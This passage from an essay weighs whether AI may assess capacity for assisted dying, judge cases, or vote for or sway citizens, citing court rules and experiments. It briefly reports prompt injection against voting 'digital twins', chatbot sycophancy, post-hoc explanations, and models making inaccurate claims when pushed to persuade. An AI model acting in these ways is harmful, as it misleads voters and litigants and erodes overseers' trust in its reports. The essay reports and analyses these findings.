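If wrongly withholding treatment and wrongly giving it are equally bad, the program should recommend withholding it only when the probability that the patient would refuse is above 50%. If wrongly withholding it is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. In the group where 70 of 100 people would refuse, a program with no other information about them would then recommend resuscitating all 100.

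Somebody has to choose *c*, and this is the kind of priority that Moor wanted humans to set. A legislature could fix one value for everybody, but people disagree about it for good reasons. The man whose mother wanted a quiet death might set *c* below one, while someone whose religion treats life as a trust from God might set it very high. The patient herself is the best person to choose it, while she is still able to.

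A patient's values may also change. Ahmad calls it the "frozen self" error when a program treats old values as current ones. Nitschke has proposed an extreme case, an implant for people with dementia that, according to Prospect, would end the wearer's life once he had ignored its signals for several days. The implant could not detect whether he had stopped understanding the signals or was in hospital with a fever. The Netherlands allows written requests for euthanasia in case of later dementia, but a doctor must assess the patient as he is now, and he may still enjoy his life.

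### What each view would reserve

People who think some acts need human feeling would reserve the conversation with the patient for humans. A request to die is addressed to someone, and they think a machine can process it but cannot hear it as another person does. This supports having a human receive the request, test the patient's capacity, and be at the bedside when the patient dies. It gives no reason to keep software out of the later review. Leo XIV would go further and reserve every irreversible decision for humans, even when the patient will never know who decided.

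On the accountability view, decisions about capacity and eligibility clearly belong to a human. Although a doctor is not a government official, the state exempts her from the law of homicide. The decisions also meet Engin and colleagues' criteria of irreversibility and moral judgment that cannot be specified. A machine could give another opinion as long as an accountable doctor made the decision. Review would also need humans with the power to refer a doctor to prosecutors, though software could flag cases for closer review.

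Those who want the better decision-maker to decide would not permanently reserve any of these steps for humans. They might already let software estimate survival, and would let a program assess capacity once it had been validated. They have no reason to trust an unvalidated avatar over a group of psychiatrists, even if the psychiatrists disagree with each other.

The view that people may choose a machine for themselves looks the most permissive, but it depends on one of the other views to settle who may assess capacity. A patient can give up her right to a human assessor only if she has capacity, which is what the assessor is supposed to determine. A defender could reply that the law generally presumes adults have capacity, so her choice of a machine counts until somebody shows otherwise. But legislatures require a test before an assisted death because they are unwilling to rely on that presumption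 when a mistake would be fatal. Once a patient has passed a test that everyone accepts, she can reasonably choose a machine for the last act, or name an AI agent to speak for her later.

For now, three of the four views support having a human assess the patient's capacity to decide, and the fourth depends on evidence that nobody has collected.

### A trial of capacity assessment

Nitschke told Bateman that he hoped to test people with both doctors and his software. This would be a start, but it would show only whether the software agreed with the doctors, who may be wrong. His organisation would also be testing its own software. A useful trial needs independent researchers and at least some cases where they know the right answer.

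Researchers could begin with patients facing ordinary decisions, such as whether to have an operation, because a doctor can still correct a mistake. Several doctors and the software would assess each patient independently. Some patients should have temporary confusion from an infection, so that after they recover they can say whether they wanted what they asked for while ill. Trained actors could play other patients, such as a woman whose son wants her house, a man with untreated depression who reasons very well, and somebody calm, well informed and under no pressure. The researchers would count how often each assessor wrongly approved or refused a request, and how often it detected the son's interest in the house or the man's depression.

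If the software did well, it could then assess people who had actually asked for an assisted death, with its verdict sealed until the human procedure was finished. Researchers could compare the cases where it disagreed with the doctors, including those where the patient later withdrew the request. They should also ask patients how each kind of interview affected them.

The trial would have to be large. When a test makes no mistakes in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A program that correctly refused all of 300 people who lacked capacity might still wrongly approve one in a hundred such people. To show that it wrongly approved fewer than one in a thousand, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 of them and find no mistakes. Nobody has held psychiatrists to that standard, so the same trial should test them too.

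## Judging: must a court be human?

Most senior judges who have spoken on the question say a court must be human. The Star's *CJ* (2026) reports that Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, sees no place for AI on the bench because it cannot replicate conscience, compassion and moral judgment. Government Career's *Top judge issues AI warning* reports that Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, said "a very important part of our democratic fabric would be lost" if people abdicated judging to machines.

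Judges have an obvious interest in reserving judging for humans. Vos warned in Sydney that lawyers and judges would damage public confidence if they appeared protectionist. His own argument for human judges relies on the text of a treaty, so others can check it.

### The argument from article 6

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone involved in a civil dispute or facing a criminal charge to a fair and public hearing, without undue delay, before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The drafters did not specify that the tribunal had to be human, presumably because in 1950 they did not imagine any other kind.

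Vos argued in Durham that an AI probably cannot be such a tribunal, starting from his point that the courts are a citizen's last resort. That point explains why it matters who judges, but it doesn't show that a machine would lack independence, and it applies fully only to the last court to hear a case. Vos concedes that if a human judge hears the appeal, many people will ask why a machine shouldn't make the routine decisions in the lower courts.

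The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, has partly answered them. It allows bodies that are not independent, such as tax offices, to impose penalties if a proper court can then reconsider both the facts and the law. But in *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984) it refused to relax the standard for ordinary courts, which must normally satisfy article 6 from the first hearing. So if an AI is not a tribunal, a state could probably still let one decide parking penalties, with a full appeal to a judge, but it could not make the same program a criminal court and rely on the appeal to satisfy article 6.

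Vos also said that a machine can mimic independence, but its response is always dictated by its programming and learning. He acknowledged that humans are products of their upbringing, environment and education, but said people understand the words "independent and impartial", when applied to humans, to allow for such differences. That is true of how people have used the words so far, but he has often been surprised by how quickly people's attitudes change.

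He also relied on the fact that machines cannot actually show mercy. That is a reason for a human to hear an offender's plea, but article 6 also covers disputes over unpaid invoices, where nobody asks for mercy.

Strasbourg's case law offers a better foundation than either of these points. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), a minister had replaced four candidates on an expert committee's list of new judges with her own choices. The court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, which includes both technical competence and moral integrity. A program could demonstrate competence in an examination, but integrity is harder to attribute to it. We usually recognise integrity in a judge by what she would risk to do the right thing, such as a promotion or a minister's goodwill, and a program has no career to risk. However, the court was considering political appointments,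 and it might interpret the merit requirement differently if a government asked it to accept a well-tested machine as a judge.

Article 6 also supports one argument for machine judges, because it guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. The Strasbourg court has found against Italy more than a thousand times because Italian courts were too slow. A nine-year wait breaches that guarantee even if the judge is fully independent.

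Vos worried that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, a court may breach article 6 whenever machine learning informs its decision, and that states might then have to soften the article. That worry seems too strong. A judge who reads a textbook or hears an expert is still the tribunal, even though the textbook is not one. The court would breach the article once she stopped deciding, for example by approving whatever the machine drafted.

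If the Strasbourg court eventually accepted machine judges, people who want human judges would need a new right. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, has argued for a right to a human decision in international human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already requires a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal", but a good program may well be competent. An express right would settle the point that Vos finds difficult, and could also protect people whose cases never reach a court. Its drafters would still have to specify which decisions it covered, whether people could waive it, and how much a human must do for a decision to count as human. Governments that want cheaper courts would have an incentive to set that last requirement low.

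### Who controls the machine?

The argument from training is stronger when it focuses on who can change the training. A judge's childhood influences her, but the government cannot change it the week before she hears a case against the government. A ministry that runs the court's software could update it before such a case to change how it decides.

Dame Victoria Sharp, then about to retire as head of the King's Bench Division of the High Court in London, warned in a 2026 lecture that AI could weaken judicial independence. Rozenberg, in *Intelligence v Independence*, quotes her as saying that a model bought by the executive "may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities". For instance, a model designed for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing. She feared that standard prompts, summaries and risk scores would gradually lead to standard outcomes. The court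 would look independent from outside, but technology that judges could not inspect or challenge would control the information they worked with.

This is the most convincing reason to doubt that an AI bought today would satisfy article 6, but a state could remove the problem. The judiciary could choose the model, fix its version for the year, publish its instructions, and let both sides test it. The state would also have to guard against commercial interests, since a court should not use a company's model to decide a claim against that company. A program run on these terms might have fewer hidden dependencies than a judge who hopes for promotion. It would also cost much more than an ordinary subscription, which may be why Sharp worried about courts buying AI mainly to save money.

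### What courts allow now

Judges in several countries already use AI, mostly to help them decide, and *Fabrication and Delegation* (Bell, 2025) collects examples. Frankfurt's district court uses an IBM tool for some 10,000 to 15,000 air passenger claims a year. The tool suggests facts and reasoning for a draft judgment, and a judge edits the draft and decides. In Singapore, judges are experimenting with having AI draft judgments for different outcomes, to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. In 2023 a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from paying for therapy. The same year Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful". Bell also repeats a report that Estonia trialled an AI for small claims under €7,000, though Estonia's justice ministry has denied developing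 a robot judge.

The rules for judges differ both in their legal force and in how much of the work they reserve:

| Rule | Legal force | What it leaves to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding regulation, but the sentence about final decisions is in the preamble | The final decision |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025, article 15 | Statute | Every assessment of facts, evidence and law |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion, December 2022 | Instructions from the top court to the courts below | The decision, however good the technology becomes |
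| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 | Guidance | Personal responsibility for whatever goes out in the judge's name |
| New South Wales, guidelines in force since February 2025 | Guidance | Writing the reasons and analysing the evidence |

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Humans must be able to oversee these systems effectively. Vos points out that this definition may cover only systems that advise judges, though he would be surprised if it excluded systems that decide cases. The preamble adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

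Italy's law goes further than requiring human oversight. Ragone (2026), in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*, explains that oversight is technical supervision, whereas reserving a decision for humans limits what a court may delegate at all. A duty of oversight alone would let a program weigh the evidence while a judge watched for malfunctions, but an Italian judge has to weigh it herself. The law is less clear about software that prepares the evidence for her. If a program reduces 400 pages of witness statements to three, it has already selected which evidence to treat as important, and the judge may never see what it left out.

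Under the Chinese opinion, AI results may serve only as a reference, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. In practice, Chinese courts use AI more than European ones do. Vos notes that China's model for criminal sentencing keeps a human in the process. Software in some Chinese courts compares rulings with earlier similar cases and flags large departures. A judge remains free to depart from the usual sentence, but she may hesitate if she knows her superiors will see the flag.

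Under English guidance, judges should check the accuracy of anything an AI provides and put nothing private into a public chatbot. The guidance would not stop a judge from asking a secure program who should win and, after some thought, agreeing with the answer. The New South Wales guidelines would, because they tell judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons or analyse evidence. Government Career quotes Bell's description of his court's general stance on AI as "hard and conservative".

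### Bell's case for caution

Vos lists nine of Bell's worries about AI, including poor training data, invented facts and sycophancy. One that would be especially troublesome in a judge is that chatbots state an answer with great confidence, then change it when somebody objects. A court that did this would decide for whichever lawyer spoke last. Vos thinks he and Bell agree more than they disagree, but he is less patient with such lists, because people already accept flaws in human judges and he considers it illogical to hold AI to a different standard.

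Bell accepts that human judges are biased but replies that their bias is less harmful than a machine's, because it is easier to detect and correct. A litigant can watch which questions a judge asks, and whether he stops paying attention when one side speaks. Bell's lecture was about arbitrators, but the reasoning covers judges too.

This is a real advantage for the person in the courtroom, but less of one for anybody studying the system as a whole. Bell cites research in which models gave systematically worse advice when a name suggested that somebody was Black or a woman, and the worst advice for names associated with Black women. Researchers could find this because they could ask a model the same question many times and change only the name. They cannot do that with a sitting judge, who would notice the repetition. Bell says that judges can learn to recognise their biases, and some presumably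 do. But a court can also refuse to use a program until it passes the test, which would be impractical to require of all its judges.

Bell's other main concern is that an AI judge may not be able to give its real reasons. A neural network spreads what it has learned over millions of numbers, so even its designers may be unable to say why it ruled as it did. It will produce an explanation if asked, but that explanation may be composed afterwards and have little to do with how it reached the result. Bell quotes the legal scholar Luis Greco, who argues that without a justification, a ruling is no better to the losing party than "a fiat pronouncement".

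Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI that predicted exactly how a good judge would rule would not be judging, because its output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of rationale a valid ruling needs. This argument is persuasive for older programs. In 2016 researchers built one that predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with up to 79% accuracy, but the word patterns it relied on are not a good reason to rule against someone. The argument is less persuasive for a model that works through the arguments in writing before it rules, since a higher court can examine each step.

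The law doesn't always require reasons for a verdict. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries may convict without giving reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the trial. Human judges, like machines, are also suspected of giving written reasons that hide the real ones.

### Sympathy and precedent

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this suspicion on human judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. The defendant came across as sympathetic in only some versions of the file, although his character had no legal bearing on the appeal. The researchers also varied whether a fairly weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent made no detectable difference to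 the rulings, but the portrayal of the defendant made a large one. The judges' written reasons nevertheless discussed precedent and policy, not the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same case to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and got the opposite result, with the precedent strongly affecting its rulings and sympathy having no such effect. Law students had ruled in much the same way in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran had little success in prompting the model to rule more like the judges.

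In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a task from an earlier experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law should govern a claim after a car accident. Some judges had to apply a firm rule and others a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time under both, while the judges did so only about half the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

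These samples are small. In the war crimes case, each comparison had about 15 judges on each side, so a rise in the share upholding the conviction from 50% to 70% would have meant only three more judges. Researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. Running a model hundreds of times doesn't really enlarge the model's side of the comparison, because it amounts to questioning a single judge hundreds of times. The judges also worked quickly, on paper, for researchers, and no real person would go to prison if they were careless.

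If the pattern is real, though, it might reveal either the "manifest fallibility" of human judges or their "superior wisdom", according to a Washington Post column summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Lawyers have argued about this for a century. Formalists want judges to apply the rules strictly, while realists expect fairness and sympathy to influence them as well. Posner described his experiments as a test of that distinction in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

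In the war crimes case the judges' sympathy looks like a defect. It helped the likeable defendant, but a defendant with the same legal case and a less appealing life story did worse. He could not complain about this on appeal, because the judges didn't mention their sympathy in their reasons.

The model followed the precedent, but this is not clearly a strength. The precedent was weak, so a good judge might reasonably have given it little weight, and treating every precedent as strong is also a mistake. The model's perfect score on the car accident is open to a similar doubt. A flexible standard is meant to leave room for judgment, and where reasonable judges may differ, the researchers' answer may not have been the only right one.

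A good judge should sometimes bend a rule. Suppose a tenant files her defence a day late because she was in hospital, and the rule makes no exception. Most people would want the judge to hear her anyway. But the law can openly give judges discretion to excuse late filing, as English law does, and then a model that follows the law would also take her hospital stay into account. Open discretion is better than secret sympathy because the landlord can see what the judge did and appeal. In cases where no legislator thought to provide discretion, a strict model will still cause some injustices that a human would have avoided, while a sympathetic human will cause others that nobody notices.

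In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support human judging rather than replicate it, out of respect for the unique value of human judgment. Their experiment shows that judges and a model differ, but not that the difference makes the judges better, which would need a separate argument.

### Sentences and verdicts

Other experiments suggest that not every model is a strict formalist. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, researchers led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila had models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for conviction, but they showed the same psychological biases as people. This isn't surprising, since models learn from what people write. Whether a model ignores an irrelevant fact probably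 depends on the model, the fact and the kind of case.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. This counts heavily in the models' favour on the argument from noise.

But a program that gave every offender five years would have no variation, so the researchers assessed accuracy by comparing the models with the judges' average sentence. Averaging the sentences of 123 judges removes most of the noise but keeps any bias the judges share. If they were all too lenient towards rapists, a model that matched their average would be too lenient as well, and one that gave the right sentence would look inaccurate. The benchmark can show whether a program sentences like a typical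 judge. Volokh asked no more than that of an AI judge, but a legislature might want more before it let a program send anyone to prison.

The jurors and the judges also worked from cases that someone else had written up. In a real trial, someone first has to decide whether the witness is lying. Volokh's proposed test with recorded testimony would be better evidence of whether machines can judge this than another set of written cases.

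### Would people think it fair?

Vos says trust in machine judges is hard to measure because about half of all litigants lose. Their complaints may have more to do with losing than with the judge. One way around this is to ask people with nothing at stake.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. In two experiments, they described legal proceedings to members of the public and asked how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the litigant had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. People rated the human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. The researchers thought that with these improvements, some people might see a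 robot court as no less fair than a human one.

Their evidence suggests that people preferred the human mostly because they believed a human would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the litigant could have her say, or whether the judge understood her perspective, mattered less. If that is right, much of the public's objection is to machines that judge badly, and the objection should weaken as machines improve. This counts against the view that judging needs human feeling, at least as an account of what most people want.

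People in the experiments only read about hearings before an AI, which is different from having to persuade one to let you keep your children. The experiments also measured impressions of fairness, and people can be wrong about fairness. Vos (2026) argues in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* that confidence in the system matters as much as outcomes. His example is the irritable judge of years ago, whose erratic decisions probably attracted no more appeals than those of his steadier successors. The example could equally serve as a warning that people will trust a bad judge if he looks like a judge. Governments could win public confidence for a poor machine in the same way, by giving it a good voice and making its hearings long.

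### From small claims to child custody

If Vos is right, article 6 requires a human court for a dispute over a £60 toaster as much as for a murder, because it does not distinguish between civil claims by value. The other arguments for human judges are stronger in some cases than in others.

The arguments for a human judge are weakest for small claims decided on documents. Nobody needs mercy, a mistake costs little, and a judge who sees only papers cannot watch anybody's face. Human judges also miss things in documents. Bell describes how an English judge, working from documents, let a forged £70 million arbitration award past the first stage of enforcement in 2023. The judge later said he had not been looking for fraud. As AI makes forgery easier, both human and machine judges will need help to detect it. A legislature could reasonably start by letting machines decide small claims, with an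 appeal to a human judge, without first settling on a theory of justice. Under the Convention, it would be safer to set up the machine as a stage before the court than as the court itself.

**Damages** for injury, which Vos considers largely mechanical, are similar once the facts are settled. England already uses a table to set damages for minor whiplash injuries, based on how long the symptoms last. But the facts are often disputed. Whether a bricklayer with a damaged shoulder will ever work again, or is exaggerating, may affect the award more than the arithmetic does. It would be sensible for a human to decide the disputed facts and a machine to calculate the sum.

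**Sentencing** is where the arguments conflict most. Prison is coercive and nobody can give back the years, so the case for an official who answers for the decision is strong. An offender who asks for mercy also has reason to want a person to hear him. But the argument from noise is strong here too, because a burglar may get three years only because his judge is harsh, and it is little comfort to him that she is human. A court could meet much of both concerns by having the judge hear the plea and choose a sentence before seeing what the program would have given. If the two sentences were far apart, she would have to explain the difference in open court. This would leave the decision with her and make hidden sympathy or dislike easier to catch.

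In **child custody**, nobody can check afterwards whether the decision was right, and the judge may have to set priorities during the case. Moor's exception for priorities and Engin and colleagues' criterion of moral judgment therefore both apply. The child has also not agreed to anything. A program could still help by finding earlier cases or testing a parent's timetable. If a parent suspects the judge is biased toward mothers or fathers, that is a reason to supervise judges more closely, but there is still no standard for showing that a machine decides better.

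### Final appeals and the growth of law

Final appeals are different because the court decides what the law will be for everybody, as well as who wins. Vos fears that the law would become "stultified" if machines made all the decisions. He points out that many cases have more than one right answer, and experiments have shown that machines can give equally compelling reasons for opposite results. He asks what would happen if two machines reached opposite answers. In his Exeter lecture, Vos also doubted that machines could adapt legal principles to a changing society as well as human judges do.

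*Judge AI* gives this fear some support. A judge that follows even a weak precedent seems unlikely to have made new law in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the ginger beer case. But GPT-4o is an old model now, and its caution may have come from its training as an assistant, which developers can alter. There is also a tension in Vos's argument, because if machines can argue equally well for either result, they can write the judgment that changes the law. Singapore's judges already use drafts for opposite outcomes in roughly this way.

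So the difficulty is more about who should choose the new rule than whether a machine could think of it. When two answers are both legally defensible, the court that picks one is making law for people who took no part in the case. Voters can at least influence who appoints human judges, and a parliament can question a minister about the appointments. A machine's choice might depend on how engineers at a private company had adjusted it. Greater accuracy in ordinary cases would not give a machine a better claim to make this choice, because the choice has no correct answer.

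The delay and expense that count against human judges in the county courts also hardly matter in the UK Supreme Court, which decides only a few dozen cases a year. Vos cannot envisage a time when human judges lose the right to resolve the most difficult and consequential cases, and the arguments about accountability, last resort and the growth of law all support his view on this point.

People learn to judge by spending years hearing ordinary cases, such as burglaries and boundary disputes. If the law reserved only final appeals for humans and machines decided everything else, the supreme court would eventually consist of people who had never decided the facts of a case. A legislature could prevent this by sending a random share of ordinary cases to human judges. With 100,000 small claims a year, a 5% share would give them 5,000 cases to learn on. Because the cases were chosen at random,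 the legislature could also use them to compare the machines' rulings with those of human judges.

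## Voting: who may cast a vote, and who may sway it?

Unlike a judge, who usually has to give reasons for her ruling, a voter can choose a candidate for his tax policy or because her grandmother always voted for his party, without explaining herself. Her vote counts as much as a professor's. Election officials check that she is entitled to vote and votes only once, not whether she chose well. Her vote matters because it is her own choice, so a machine that picked better candidates would still not be doing her job.

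The view that the better decision-maker should decide is weakest for voting, because elections are one of the main ways a country chooses its goals, and even Moor would not leave that choice to computers.

Some philosophers value elections partly for reaching right answers. They can cite a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 1,001 people vote on a question that has a correct answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right independently of the others, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argued for giving knowledgeable citizens more power, and one might extend his argument to a knowledgeable machine. But a choice between lower taxes and more hospitals has no correct answer of the kind the theorem requires. The theorem also requires independent voters, and copies of one program would not be independent.

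Voters can still make mistakes by their own standards. A woman who wants cheaper buses but hasn't read a party's manifesto may vote for it without knowing that it plans to raise fares. A machine could help her without replacing her goals, which is the main attraction of giving machines a role in elections. Machines could have their own votes, vote on people's behalf, or hold office.

### A vote of its own

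Hardly anyone now proposes giving AI systems votes, but some American states have passed laws that deny them *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and duties. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Tennessee and counts bills in twelve states. Ohio's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would also declare AI systems nonsentient.

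These laws have little to do with voting. Companies and children are legal persons, but in almost all elections neither can vote. An AI could likewise become a legal person, able to own property or be sued, without getting a vote. A state that wants only humans to vote can say so in its election law, without taking a position on whether machines are conscious.

The best reason for the law to reserve voting for humans is that software is easy to copy. Companies that owned property in Newark, Delaware, could once vote in local referendums, and in 2018 one property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of different companies. Setting up a company takes some paperwork, but the owner of an AI could start a million copies on the morning of an election. A legislature could allow one vote per model, but it would then have to decide whether two versions with slightly different settings were one voter or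 two.

Copying would remain a problem even if machines turned out to have feelings and interests. Such machines might have a claim to legal protection, but humans could speak for them, as adults now do for children, without any machine having a vote.

### A machine that votes for you

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed *augmented democracy*, in which each citizen would have a software agent, or digital twin, that learned her political views and could take part in decisions for her. Voters in a representative democracy choose between bundles of policies, so somebody who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy can't vote for both. Few people have time to study every bill, but their twins could. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes letting the twins vote directly on all legislation.

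The proposal depends on how well a twin can predict its owner's choices. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Online, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then had each model predict the choices of people in the other half from a description of each person, including age, sex, education and political leaning.

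The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models mostly did better than a simple rule that assumes left-wingers always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives Bolsonaro's. They could also predict which of two policies from the same candidate a person would prefer, which the rule cannot do. But they were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for people without one.

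These were small or old models, and current ones would probably do better. A more basic limitation is that the models had no data on the individual's own earlier choices. They predicted what somebody of the same age, education and politics would pick, which is closer to an opinion poll than to a personal representative. The models were more successful when used as a poll. Choices from only 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised that to about 75%.

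More recent models also mispredict how groups vote. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model to predict how Americans voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models were right about roughly 85% of individuals, but they got some demographic groups' vote shares wrong by 10 percentage points or more. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help, because the models kept making the same mistakes. Telling a model to be fair could double its error for a group.

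Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split between two candidates, and their twins get 150 of the votes wrong. If 75 of the mistakes go each way, the result is still a tie. If 100 favour one candidate and 50 the other, the first wins by 550 to 450. The tied total would be accurate enough for a poll, but 150 people would still have had their votes cast for the candidate they didn't want, and could fairly say that they hadn't voted.

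Hidalgo's supporters can point out that some democracies already let one person vote on another's behalf. In Britain, France and the Netherlands, a voter who can't get to the polling station may appoint a proxy. The voter has to trust the proxy, because the secret ballot makes it impossible to check how the proxy voted.

A human proxy, however, normally carries out a choice that the voter has made. If she tells her brother to vote Green, he only casts the vote for her, and a machine that did the same would be little more than an electronic ballot. A digital twin that votes on bills she has never heard of also decides how to vote.

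Digital twins could also concentrate votes far more than human proxies do. A Dutch voter may cast votes for at most two other people, so a dishonest proxy can do little damage. But one company might run the twins of ten million citizens, and a small change to its software could decide a referendum. Even people who kept their own vote would then live under laws that the company had in effect chosen. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns of this kind of concentration in systems where voters can pass their votes to a trusted delegate, because one capable AI agent could collect delegations from a great many people.

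Outsiders could also interfere. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies *prompt injection*, in which an attacker writes text that changes a language model's behaviour, for example by making it suppress some opinions when it summarises a debate. If the wording of a bill could influence the twins in this way, a single sentence could sway millions of them. A twin would also need a detailed record of its owner's politics, which an employer or a government might want to see.

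Counting one vote per person makes citizens' equality concrete and visible, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives as a further reason to keep ordinary voting. Anyone can understand a ballot count, but few people could check how a model had turned a conversation about somebody's values into a vote on fishing quotas.

Twins may still be useful before the vote. *Habermolt* (2026) describes an experimental platform where an agent interviews its user, discusses issues with other people's agents while she is away, and lets her inspect and correct the result. A parliament could use such discussions to learn which parts of a bill people dislike. If an agent misrepresents its user, she can correct it before the bill becomes law.

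### Machines in office

A few candidates have run for office promising to let a chatbot shape or make their decisions. In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would collect voters' opinions and help to form his policies. He got 179 votes. The following month, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to leave the city's decisions to a chatbot called VIC, and got 327. During the campaign OpenAI, the California company whose model VIC used, took action against the chatbot under its rules against political campaigning. If Miller had won, OpenAI might have been able to cut off the chatbot he relied on to run the city.

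In both elections the man was the legal candidate, so the arrangement was less radical than it sounded. Politicians may take advice from anyone, and many vote as their party tells them. Voters who disliked VIC's decisions could have voted Miller out at the next election. They would have had more reason to complain if he had concealed the chatbot from them.

Albania went further, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella in September 2025 as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, largely because it found that it could not review decrees of this kind and that the members had no standing to bring the case. According to Albanian Daily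 News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court added that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability.

Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's full reasons, published on 9 November, which describe Diella as a program without legal capacity. Diella is a tool for processing data in public procurement and is not legally a minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

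The ruling keeps public power with humans, but because Diella isn't a minister, the constitutional rules on who may be a minister, and on which other positions a minister may not hold, don't apply to it. Those rules help to protect the public from ministers with conflicts of interest. The people who build and adjust Diella may also have such conflicts, for example a relative in the construction business. A firm that loses a contract after Diella's analysis needs to know which human made the decision, so the government should name that person for every tender.

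### How far can a chatbot move a voter?

A machine may influence many votes without having a vote or holding office. Two large studies of this appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The models were instructed to argue for a given side on one of 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the leading models of the time moved people by about 9 to 12 points. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of one model's effect remained.

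Personal information added less than one point to the chatbots' persuasive effect, though many people fear that a chatbot will use what it knows about them to find their weak points. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence persuaded people most, but it also made the models less reliable. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A combination of methods chosen for maximum persuasion would have moved people by an estimated 16 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

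The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The chatbots probably made errors because they produced so many claims so quickly. A law against false statements by chatbots would be worth having for its own sake, but an accurate, one-sided chatbot could still change many minds.

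*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Nature*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American presidential election of 2024 or in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. More than 2,000 Americans took part. After about six minutes, the model supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

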